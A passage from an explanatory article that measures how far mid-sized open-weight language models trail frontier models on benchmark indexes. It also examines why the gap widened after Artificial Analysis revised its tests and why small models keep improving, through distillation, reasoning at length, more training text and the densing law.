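| Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 | July 29, 2025 | mid-2025 | 53 | o3-mini, high (55), January 30, 2025 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | February 24, 2026 | 4.0 | 42 | GPT-5, medium (42), August 6, 2025 | 6.6 |
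| Gemma 4 31B | April 2, 2026 | 4.0 | 39 | GPT-5, low (39), August 6, 2025 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | mid-August 2026 | 4.1.1 | 52 | GPT-5.4 (about 53), March 5, 2026 | about 5 |

Most of these figures are minimums. For example, if another proprietary model had reached 42 before GPT-5, Qwen3.5 27B would be further behind than the table shows.

The last row depends on an inference. yaroslavvb found that GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were level on version 4.1. Two months later, GLM-5.2 was a point ahead of Qwen3.8-27B, so GPT-5.4 was probably about a point ahead too. Qwen3.8-27B may instead match a frontier model older than GPT-5.4, but not much older, because it outscored Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, as users noted in the discussion anana_ started. The lag is therefore five or six months.

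That score also requires the model's highest reasoning setting. On the current version of the index, Artificial Analysis gives Qwen3.8-27B 20 points at that setting, 16 on low and 10 with reasoning turned off. The model is further behind the frontier than the table suggests when someone runs it on low to save time.

Users disagreed about whether the score of 52 reflected the model's ability. One wrote that the model was much worse than others with similar scores, and took this as a sign that the index was flawed. Another, kmike84, ran a private test in which the model had to plan a software extension from a vague request, research alternatives and then build it. Kmike84 found no sign of tuning to benchmarks and called the result a tie with DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, a much larger model that also scored 52. One person's test is weak evidence, although Alibaba could not have trained the model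 for this one because it was private.

### A longer lag on Epoch's index

Epoch AI has not repeated its gaming-card study, but its capability index (ECI) now covers some of the same models. Epoch's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* gives the hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B an ECI score of 144. An open model that Google released on April 2, 2026, the same day as Gemma 4, also scores 144.

If the frontier rose steadily from 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024) to 150 (GPT-5, August 2025), it passed 144 in early April 2025. That puts the Qwen model about eleven months behind the frontier at release and the Google model about twelve.

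These lags are several months longer than Artificial Analysis's, for at least two reasons. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scores 5 points lower than Qwen3.5 27B on the Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis matched the small models to GPT-5 on its low and medium settings, which is an easier target than GPT-5 at full strength. The steady rise is an assumption, so an error of a month or two is likely. "GPT-5 level" in the April headline still looks generous, because these two models scored 6 points below GPT-5 on Epoch's scale.

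Downloaded models don't improve, so their rank falls quickly. At release, Qwen 3.5 Flash ranked 28th of 165 models in Epoch's data, and it is now tied for 106th of 248. The best score has risen to 173.

### Models of 40 to 150 billion parameters

Someone with a workstation or a data-centre card can run models several times larger than these, but for most of 2026 the extra size added surprisingly little capability.

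In August 2025, Willison quoted an Artificial Analysis assessment that ranked gpt-oss-120b above o3-mini but below o4-mini and o3. OpenAI had released o3-mini in late January 2025 and the other two in mid-April, so gpt-oss-120b was between four and six months behind. That gap was slightly smaller than the one for the best models that could run on gaming cards that summer.

By April 2026 the advantage had gone, with Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.5 122B A10B tied at 42, although the larger model needs more than four times the memory. In August, a Hacker News commenter reported that Qwen3.8-27B beat every model in Artificial Analysis's medium class.

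The evidence supports the report. On July 30, about two weeks before Qwen3.8-27B came out, Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) gave the 276-billion-parameter Inkling Small a score of 40 and stated that no open model of its size or smaller scored higher. Every model in the medium class therefore scored 40 or below. A small revision to the index in August raised GLM-5.2's score by about 2 points, far less than the 12 that a medium model would have needed to catch up.

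One reason for the upset is that the comparison was partly between a new small model and older medium ones. An earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' ranking, *Comparación de modelos de IA medianos con pesos abiertos (40B-150B)*, has Qwen3.5 122B A10B and Mistral Medium 3.5 in the lead, followed by Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Alibaba had replaced its 27-billion-parameter model twice since February, but it released no 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 alongside Qwen3.8-27B. The other leading Chinese developers were focusing on far larger models.

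The designs differ as well. Most medium models are mixtures of experts with few active parameters, whereas Qwen3.8-27B is dense. A rule of thumb that one of the commenters cites estimates a mixture's effective size as the geometric mean of its two parameter counts:

effective size = √(total × active).

By this rule, Qwen3.5 122B A10B is equivalent to a dense model of about 35 billion parameters, or √(122 × 10). That is only slightly larger than a dense 27-billion-parameter model, which fits the tie in April.

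The rule doesn't explain the August results, though. It gives DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, an effective size of about 61 billion, yet that model only tied with Qwen3.8-27B. By the same rule, Mistral Medium 3.5, a dense model with 128 billion parameters, should have beaten Qwen easily, but it didn't. Alibaba's training evidently mattered more than parameter count. Qwen3.8-27B also reasons at great length before it answers, which improves its scores but makes it slow and expensive to run.

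Developers have since returned to the medium class. Artificial Analysis now ranks Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and InclusionAI's Ling-3.0-flash-VL highest among medium models on the Progress Index. Ling-3.2-air, a newer Ling model, has 124 billion parameters and scores 23 on the current Intelligence Index, compared with 20 for Qwen3.8-27B. It led the mid-sized models only until early December.

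### Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen4 35B A3B

Two mid-sized models came out within two weeks of each other in late 2026. Thinking Machines, the San Francisco company co-founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released the first, Inkling 2 Mini, on November 20. It has 26 billion parameters and an unusual looped design, in which half of its 24 layers run three times for each token. It uses only 3.1 billion different parameters per token but does as much arithmetic as an unlooped model with 5.4 billion active parameters.

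Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). Qwen3.8-27B and another open model, Nanbeige4.3-33B, also score 20. Inkling 2 Mini was therefore no more capable than models people could already run at home, but it matched Qwen3.8-27B's score with about a fifth as many active parameters.

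The contrast is greater with Thinking Machines' own flagship, Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from July. Inkling scores 12 in Artificial Analysis' *Inkling*, where the median for open models of similar size is 23. It needs a large server, and four months later the company had a better model with about a thirty-seventh of the parameters. Because Inkling was weak for its size, this improvement is better evidence of how much room the company had to improve than of how giant models perform in general.

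Alibaba released Qwen4 35B A3B on December 4. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report from the same day, reports that it scored 25 on the Intelligence Index. That is the highest score of any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters. It is 5 points above Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8-27B, and 2 points above the median for the giant open models. GPT-6 Luna, the successor to the light OpenAI model that Qwen3.8-27B tied in August, scores 28.

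Alibaba's own tests show an uneven improvement. Qwen4 35B A3B beat Qwen3.8-27B on 10 of 12 benchmarks and beat Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has over 100 billion parameters, on 6 of 12. On two software engineering tests, it led Flash-Next by 61.8 to 58.7 on DeepSWE but trailed it by 16.1 to 27.1 on FrontierCode.

DeepSWE also gives an idea of how fast this part of the market moves. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reported 48.2% on the same version of the test, which it said was the highest score of any open model under 100 billion parameters. Two weeks later Alibaba reported a score nearly 14 points higher. Each company published its own result, and differences in set-up could account for some of the gap.

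The "35B" model has 57 billion parameters, according to Qwen's download page. 智东西 reports that 35 billion of them form the language model proper, 2 billion belong to a module that predicts several tokens at once, and 20 billion are in n-gram embeddings, a large table of stored information about short sequences of tokens. The model looks up only the few entries that match the current text, so the table adds almost no arithmetic and does not have to be in the graphics card's memory. Unsloth's 3-bit version needs 18 GB of memory and another 20 GB of disk space.

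This makes comparisons by size harder. Artificial Analysis lists Qwen4 35B A3B as a small model, but at 57 billion parameters it would count as medium. The label hardly matters to someone with a 24 GB card, since the model fits and runs fast. One owner of an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, got 123 tokens a second from a 4-bit version.

### Is the lag changing?

The lags at release in the table show little sign of a trend. The shortest, three months, belongs to QwQ-32B, which came out when developers had just learned how to copy o1's approach to reasoning. The others range from about five to eight months. Qwen3.8-27B has a shorter lag than EXAONE 4.0 but a longer one than QwQ-32B, so whether the lag appears to have shrunk or grown depends on which earlier model is used for comparison.

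The figures at release also leave out how much the lag grows before a better model comes out. From mid-August to early December, no model under 40 billion parameters scored higher than Qwen3.8-27B on the Intelligence Index. Over that time, its lag behind GPT-5.4's level grew from about five months to nine, and averaged about seven. Epoch's average lag for the best open models of any size was four months in the first five months of 2026.

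Qwen4 35B A3B has shortened the lag again, but it is uncertain by how much. It scores 5 points more than Qwen3.8-27B, so if Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.4 are still about level on the current version of the index, it is less than nine months behind. If the newer tests have put GPT-5.4 ahead of Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen4 35B A3B may still score below GPT-5.4, which would make its lag more than nine months.

The lag has probably been roughly steady, at about twice that of the best open models. If a seven-month lag also applied to METR's software tasks, then at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the frontier would handle tasks nearly four times as long as the best mid-sized model could (2^(7 ÷ 3.6)). With the 5.5-month doubling time that Mozilla used, the ratio would be about 2.4.

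## Where harder tests reopen the gap

Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index in August 2026. The same model scored 20 in early December, after Artificial Analysis had replaced most of the tests in the index. The leading proprietary models lost far fewer points than Qwen. On the newer tests, mid-sized models look much further from the frontier than they did in the summer.

### From 52 to 20

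The August score comes from version 4.1.1 of the index, which combined nine tests. The current version, 5.0.2, also has nine. Artificial Analysis kept AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, nearly unchanged, swapped three tests for harder editions, and replaced the other five with new ones. The new tests mostly involve long tasks, such as changing the code of a real software project or producing reports from thousands of business files.

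On September 4, the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, because the best models now score too high for it to separate them. A second September revision added a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, in which a model works at a computer's command line. Raschka was using version 5.0 by November 1.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 5.0 | Change |
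|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 50 | −16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 57 | −4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 24 | −28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52 | 20 | −32 |

The newer scores for the two flagships come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* and *GPT-6 Astra*. Luna's score of 24 comes from *GPT-5.6 Luna*, a page on a model-listing site. The page doesn't include a version number for the score, but Luna still scored 38 in September, so 24 fits only version 5.

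Qwen went from 9 points behind GPT-6 Astra to 37 behind. Astra is no longer OpenAI's best model, so the gap to the current leader is probably larger. But Luna, the light proprietary model that Qwen tied with in August, fell almost as far as Qwen. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, a giant open model that had been a point ahead of Qwen, was down to 36 by the second September revision, when the leaders scored 53. The new tests separate the strongest models from all the others, both open and proprietary.

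The new tests also changed the ranking of the top frontier models. Fable 5.1 led Astra by 5 points on the old version and trails it by 7 on the new one. Since changing the tests can produce a 12-point swing between two models, some of Qwen's fall must also reflect which tests are included.

The Artificial Analysis methodology gives each of four categories a quarter of the index, or up to 25 points. Applying its weights to Qwen's results breaks the model's score of 20 into 9.9 points for knowledge work, 6.8 for general knowledge and reasoning, 2.8 for coding and 0.5 for science. Coding and science make up half the index but account for only about a sixth of Qwen's points.

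### Older and newer tests side by side

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Frontier model | Frontier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (older) | 90.5% | Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (older) | 79.8% | Claude Opus 5 | 89% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 48.2% | GPT-6 Astra | 68.5% |
| GDP.pdf | 16.4% | GPT-6 Astra | 33.2% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 14.9% | GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5.6% | GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% |
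| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 0.5% | GPT-6 Astra | 68.1% |

Artificial Analysis ran all the Qwen tests and produced most of the frontier scores. The last figures for FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and differences in set-up could shift them by a few points. The GPQA score for Fable 5 is the least reliable because Dataconomy's *Claude Fable 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback)* prints it as "926%", presumably a misprint for 92.6%.

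Qwen's and Fable 5's scores on GPQA Diamond differ by about four of the 198 questions, and both are far above the 65% that experts with PhDs achieve. A test like this can show that a model has reached a certain level, but not how far another model has gone beyond it.

Terminal-Bench gives the clearest comparison, because the same two models were tested on two versions of it. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5, the leading model when Qwen3.8-27B came out, scored 89% on version 2.1, about 9 points above Qwen. According to Artificial Analysis, Opus 5 scored 49% on version 4.0. Qwen scored 5.6%, with 11 successes in 198 attempts (66 tasks, three tries each). It scored the same on version 4.1, which has the same tasks but updated checks on the results.

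Longer tasks will widen a gap like this because small differences in reliability compound. If one task on the new edition were equivalent to six on the old one, all of which had to go right, Opus 5 would succeed 0.89⁶ ≈ 50% of the time, almost exactly its real score. Qwen would succeed 0.798⁶ ≈ 26% of the time, but its real score is less than a quarter of that. Compounding therefore explains a good part of Qwen's fall but not all of it. Either the new tasks require something that Qwen mostly lacks, or its score on the old edition overstated its ability. The new edition also has different time allowances, which may have lowered Qwen's score because it is slow and writes at length before it acts.

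Terminal-Bench-Science consists of 70 research workflows written by specialists in fields from biology to engineering. Qwen scored 0.5%, or one success in 210 attempts. Anthropic reports a score of 74.6% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Scoring rules also affect the size of the gap. AutomationBench-AA, which simulates office work across programs such as Gmail and Salesforce, gives partial credit for each objective a model completes, unless the model does something forbidden. Qwen's score on it is 70% of Astra's. On GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents, a model passes a task only if its answer meets all of about 13 criteria, and Qwen's score is half of Astra's. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, a model that met 92% of them would pass 33% of the tasks, and one that met 87% would pass 16%, so a 5-point difference in the share of criteria met would double the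 score. The stricter rule is reasonable if one serious error makes an answer useless, but too harsh if someone will check and correct the answer anyway.

FrontierCode works in a similar way. Its tasks are changes to real open-source projects. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, a solution scores zero if it fails any criterion that a project's maintainer would require for approval in code review.

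Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, first with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (65.2%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (64.1%). On this test, the best open-weight model keeps up with the best proprietary ones, but a model that fits on a graphics card scores far below both.

### Factual recall

AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions from fields such as law, medicine, finance and science, which models must answer from memory. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the January revision of the index, explains the scoring. A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer counts as zero:

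score = percentage right − percentage wrong.

A model that answers 40% of the questions correctly scores −20 if it answers the rest incorrectly, but 40 if it leaves them unanswered.

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis announced that two mid-sized models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, had reached GPT-5's level overall. On this test, however, they scored −42 and −45, while GPT-5 scored −10 at both of the settings they had matched. The 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored −30, which closed 12 of the 32 points between Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5. On the index as a whole, the same increase in size closed only 3 of 15 points. Knowledge evidently depends more on size than the other abilities in the index do.

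Qwen3.8-27B handles the test much better, mainly because it guesses less. It answers 17.3% of the questions correctly. Of the remainder, it gets 28.6% wrong and declines the others, which makes wrong answers about 24% of the total and gives a score of about −6. Its predecessor's −42 was only possible with wrong answers to at least 42% of the questions. (Artificial Analysis revised the test in between, so the comparison is approximate.)

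Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it in September. It gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the remaining questions instead of declining them. That is about 24% of all questions, about the same share as Qwen. But Fable answered nearly four times as many questions correctly, while Qwen declined 59% of them. The current index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy and 5% to not guessing, so Qwen earns 3.6 points for declining and 1.7 for correct answers.

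Web search would probably let Qwen3.8-27B supply many of the single facts it now declines to give. Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience without tools, so the scores don't directly measure how much search would help. But with search, the model could read an answer instead of recalling it, and Qwen reads well. It scores 82% on AA-LCR, which asks questions about collections of documents of up to 100,000 tokens. GDP.pdf also supplies the full text of every document, and Qwen meets nearly as many of its criteria as Astra does, if the estimate above is roughly right.

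It would help less where a model needs background knowledge to know what to look for or to recognise a wrong answer. On GPQA Diamond, for example, skilled people from outside the field scored only 34% even with web access, while experts scored 65%.

### Longer lags in cybersecurity and spatial reasoning

Open models also trail the frontier by longer in some fields than on the general indexes. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes two such results from autumn 2026. Both cover open models of any size, so mid-sized ones are presumably further behind.

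In cybersecurity, the best open model was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Its score in October roughly matched that of the best proprietary models six to seven months earlier. Epoch estimates that open models generally lag by four or six months, depending on how strictly it defines catching up, so the extra delay in cybersecurity could be zero to three months. A model this far behind can still be dangerous. In a separate experiment, Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

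The other result comes from a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses 60 photos of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months. If the rise was steady, that lag amounts to about 36 percentage points. A buyer who needs a model to understand photos of physical objects would notice that gap immediately, but couldn't predict it from the average lag across all fields.

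### Did developers tune the models to the old tests?

Qwen may have fallen because its old scores were inflated. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, this can happen when test questions leak into the training data, or when researchers, knowingly or not, adjust a model until it does well on a particular test. Artificial Analysis responded to this risk by raising the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% in June to 45% in September. In version 5, their weight is at least 50%, counting only the tests that Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* marks as private.

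If tuning were the main cause, Qwen should do worst on the private tests, but the table shows nearly the reverse. Relative to GPT-6 Astra, Qwen's best results include a private test, AutomationBench-AA, and its worst are on two public ones, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Alibaba may have had little chance to tune for those two public tests, which Artificial Analysis adopted only after Qwen3.8-27B came out. Developers can also practice on the public portion of AutomationBench.

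FrontierCode is a slightly better check because the questions in both of its recent versions are private. Qwen scored 34.2% on version 1.1 and 14.9% on version 2.0, so harder tasks alone can cause a large drop.

None of this rules out tuning to public tests, which Epoch and SemiAnalysis both worry about. Comparing an old test with a harder new one can't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of difficulty. To isolate tuning, researchers would have to write new questions as hard as those in an old public test and give both sets to small and large models.

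### Is the cause size?

The evidence is stronger that small models have real limits, at least in factual recall and long technical tasks. The larger Qwen3.5 knew more than the smaller one, although the same company trained both. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from an open-weight developer, reached the top of Terminal-Bench 4.0, which suggests that Qwen3.8-27B struggles there for some reason other than being open. Luna's drop shows the same weakness in a light model whose developer has large advantages in data and training.

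But a high parameter count alone doesn't produce high scores on the new tests. The median giant open model is only 3 points ahead of Qwen3.8-27B, and the far smaller Qwen4 35B A3B is ahead of that median. Two cheap proprietary models, Meta's Muse Ember and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, reached 36 in November, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Meta and Anthropic don't publish these models' sizes, so both may be much larger than anything that runs at home. If they aren't, models that do run at home still have a lot of room to improve.

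### Are the tests chosen to favour the frontier?

Artificial Analysis openly seeks tests that the best models have not yet mastered. When it revised the index in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) said that harder tasks would "better separate frontier models". The January revision had the same purpose. According to VentureBeat, that revision cut the top scores from 73 to 50 to leave room for improvement.

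This policy tends to widen the score gap between the leaders and smaller models at each revision, even if no model has changed. A test leaves the index when it no longer separates the leaders, which is often when mid-sized models have nearly caught up on it. On its replacement, the leaders score somewhere in the middle of the range and smaller models may score close to zero. The gap can then narrow until the next revision. Comparing the gap just before a revision with the gap just after it can therefore wrongly suggest that smaller models have lost ground.

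The weights show how much the choice of tests matters. Three of them, Terminal-Bench-Science, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench, account for about 20 of the 37 points between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Astra:

0.15 × (68.1 − 0.5) + 0.15 × (42.8 − 14.9) + 0.10 × (59.1 − 5.6) ≈ 19.7.

Terminal-Bench-Science alone contributes 10 points. Without these three tests, and with the remaining weights scaled up to 100%, the gap would still be about 29 points, more than three times the gap on the summer version, so the choice of a few extreme tests cannot explain most of the change.

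The new tests were also hard for frontier models. When Cognition introduced FrontierCode, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on its 50 hardest tasks. Anthropic now reports 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on version 2.0. The versions differ, but the scores look more like progress on a hard test than the result of picking a test that frontier models had already mastered.

Tuning probably explains some of the gap, though the evidence for it here is thin. Most of the gap seems to be a real difference in ability on long, difficult tasks, which the summer index gave little weight and the new one emphasises. How much that difference matters depends on the work. The one success in 210 attempts is relevant to an engineer who wants a model to carry out a research workflow unaided. The 82% on AA-LCR is a better guide for someone who mainly asks questions about documents of moderate length, even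 though that test is no longer in the index.

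## Why smaller models keep improving, and what limits them

Qwen3.8-27B is far more capable than GPT-3 was in 2020, with less than a sixth as many parameters. Developers get more out of each parameter by training on more text, teaching models to imitate larger ones and to reason at length, and improving training data and model design. These methods improve a model's skills much more than its recall of facts, and most of them also improve large models.

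### More text per parameter

Training a dense model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. In 2022, DeepMind found that the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. It used that ratio to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

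The Chinchilla rule ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which depends on the model's size and not on how long it trained. A developer who expects heavy use, or who wants the model to fit on one graphics card, does better to train a smaller model for longer. LG trained EXAONE 4.0 32B on 14 trillion tokens, or 438 per parameter. For the same training cost, the rule would have recommended a model with about 150 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens:

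6 × 32 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 6 × 150 billion × 3 trillion ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

The larger model would probably have been better, but it would have needed nearly five times the memory.

According to Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter*, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models has grown by a factor of 3.1 each year.

| Model | Date | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
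|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (not open) | March 2022 | 20 | 20 |
| BLOOM-176B | July 2022 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 214 | 214 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 554 | 554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 400 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 484 | 16 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 438 | 438 |

Part of that growth comes from a low starting point, because BLOOM and some other open models of 2022 were trained on far less text than recommended under the rule. From Chinchilla to EXAONE, the growth is about 2.5 times a year.

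The extra text helped Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba trained on 18 trillion tokens, come within what Cloutier and colleagues called "striking distance" of GPT-4o. The model has about a sixth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B and, by Epoch's figures, took a fifth as much computation to train.

But the returns diminish. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, use a standard formula for a model's prediction error:

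error = a/N^α + b/D^β,

where a, b, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. More text shrinks only the second term. However long a 27-billion-parameter model trains, the first term stays where its size puts it, unless the developer also improves the data or the design. Giant mixtures of experts may have more to gain from extra text, because they have seen so little of it relative to their total size.

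### Learning from larger models

Distillation originally meant training a small model to reproduce the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, assigns to every possible next token. Developers now use the word more loosely for training on text the teacher generates. A teacher's worked solution to a hard problem is useful training text because it includes the intermediate steps, which web pages often leave out.

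DeepSeek demonstrated the method in January 2025 by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from its own R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports the results and estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of training text. That is about 1/4,500 of the text Alibaba originally used to train the models.

| Model | Total parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
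|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | about 670 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored within 3 points of it on MATH, though R1 takes about 20 times as much memory at the same precision. The gap was wider on AIME and GPQA, and much wider for the smallest distilled models. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. These savings differ too much for either test to be a reliable guide to the savings on work in general.

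For broad ability, Epoch's evidence suggests that distillation reduces the number of parameters needed several-fold. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. According to the essay, a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher would be unlikely to keep all of the teacher's broad abilities.

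Compression did less well when Xiao and colleagues compared several small models with the larger ones that developers had distilled or pruned (cut down by removing less important parts) to make them. Only Gemma-2-9B had more ability per parameter than its larger original. They suspect the others were not trained for long enough after compression. The models they studied had not yet been trained in reasoning, so the findings don't contradict the R1 results, but they suggest that distillation works best when combined with long training.

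### Reasoning at length

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of steps, notice errors and try other approaches before they answer.

A developer can make up for having fewer parameters by letting the model write more tokens. Producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so a dense 27-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens does about as much arithmetic as a dense 270-billion-parameter model that writes 1,000. The smaller model needs a tenth of the memory for its parameters. On a home computer, memory is often a tighter limit than speed, and the user may be willing to wait.

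Qwen3.8-27B loses half its Intelligence Index score with reasoning turned off. Comparing models by parameter count leaves out the extra tokens used for reasoning, so it makes reasoning models look more efficient than they are. Xiao and colleagues suggest that future comparisons should count the arithmetic a model does to produce an answer.

Reasoning can only partly substitute for size. A model can calculate the product of two large numbers it has never seen, but it can't deduce the year an obscure museum opened. Reinforcement learning is also easiest where a program can check the result, as in maths and coding, and much harder where the work needs an expert's judgement. Distillation helps a model learn reasoning, but Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that developers typically need large-scale reinforcement learning as well.

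### Better data and designs

Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in small models up to 2024 to more and better training text. Meta trained its first Llama models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion carefully filtered tokens.

Filtering matters because useless text competes for space in the model. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented facts mixed with seven times as much junk. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the junk cut the useful knowledge the models stored by a factor of 20. Putting a marker in front of the useful passages, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of two, because the models learned on their own to prioritize the marked source. With 1,000 appearances per fact, the loss was only a factor of 1.3 even without a marker.

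Some design changes save arithmetic, as a mixture of experts does, and others save memory by shrinking the key-value cache, which grows with the length of the text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how a 2019 method made long inputs practical but reduced quality, and how later methods recovered most of the lost quality while keeping the cache small. Qwen3.8-27B uses one of these later methods, which partly explains why it can handle long documents on a single graphics card.

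Few of these changes are specific to small models. Frontier developers can filter their data just as carefully, and some designs save more compute as training runs grow. Epoch AI notes that this is true of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues combine all this progress in one number, which they call capability density. They define it as the size of a standard reference model that would match a given model's performance, divided by the given model's actual size:

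density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters.

A 3-billion-parameter model that performs like a 9-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

To estimate effective size, the researchers first trained six very small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted the error formula above to find how error falls as size grows. They then used larger, fully trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts error into a benchmark score. For a new model, they work backwards from its score to an error, and from that error to a parameter count, assuming the reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens.

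They applied the method to 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The highest density at each date followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln(maximum density) = A × t + B,

where t is the number of days since the release of the first Llama model in February 2023. The fitted value of A is 0.0073, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ 0.0073, or about 95 days. A later version of the study covers 51 models released up to April 2025. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives its doubling time as 3.5 months, or about an elevenfold gain in a year.

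As an example, the researchers compare Mistral-7B, released on September 27, 2023, with MiniCPM-1-2.4B, which came out 127 days later and performed about as well. The law predicts that density will grow by a factor of 2^(127/95), or 2.5, over 127 days, so the newer model should need about 40% as many parameters, and it had about 35%. The fit is good, but the researchers picked the pair, and their own team developed MiniCPM.

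The law describes only the densest model at each date, so it doesn't predict how long a small model will take to match a particular large one. For example, GLM-5.2 has 28 times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B. Under the law, closing that gap should take 4.8 doublings, or about 17 months. Qwen3.8-27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index after about two months. GLM-5.2 is a mixture of experts and was probably far from the densest model of its time. Xiao and colleagues similarly note that Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open models of 2024 but not among the densest.

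Density is also hard to measure. The largest reference model has under a billion parameters, so every estimate for a mid-sized model extrapolates far beyond the sizes the researchers trained. The calculation also magnifies small inaccuracies. If α were one third, lowering the size-related part of the error by 10% would raise the effective size by 37%. Near the top of a benchmark, where the S-curve is flat, a difference of a point or two in the score can greatly change the estimate.

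The densing law paper acknowledges that the doubling time depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference model, and that some developers train on text that resembles the tests. Developers of newer models have had more opportunity to do this, which would exaggerate the trend. Benjamin and Lawrence, who examined related work in 2026, called the paper "very suspect", but they gave no reasons, so their verdict adds little. The best evidence against applying the law to everything comes from tests of factual recall.

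### Facts don't compress like skills

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) divides what a model learns into procedures and facts. A short procedure for addition covers endless cases, and better training can find a more compact version of it. But identifying the year a university was founded takes about 9 bits, even when the year is known to fall between 1500 and 2025, and no model design can remove that need.

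To test the idea, Li wrote 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity and tested open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on them. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Among models of the same size, newer ones improved on older ones by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law would have implied a gain of 1.29 points a month.

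Li also calculated how fast developers' published scores on other tests rose, again holding size constant.

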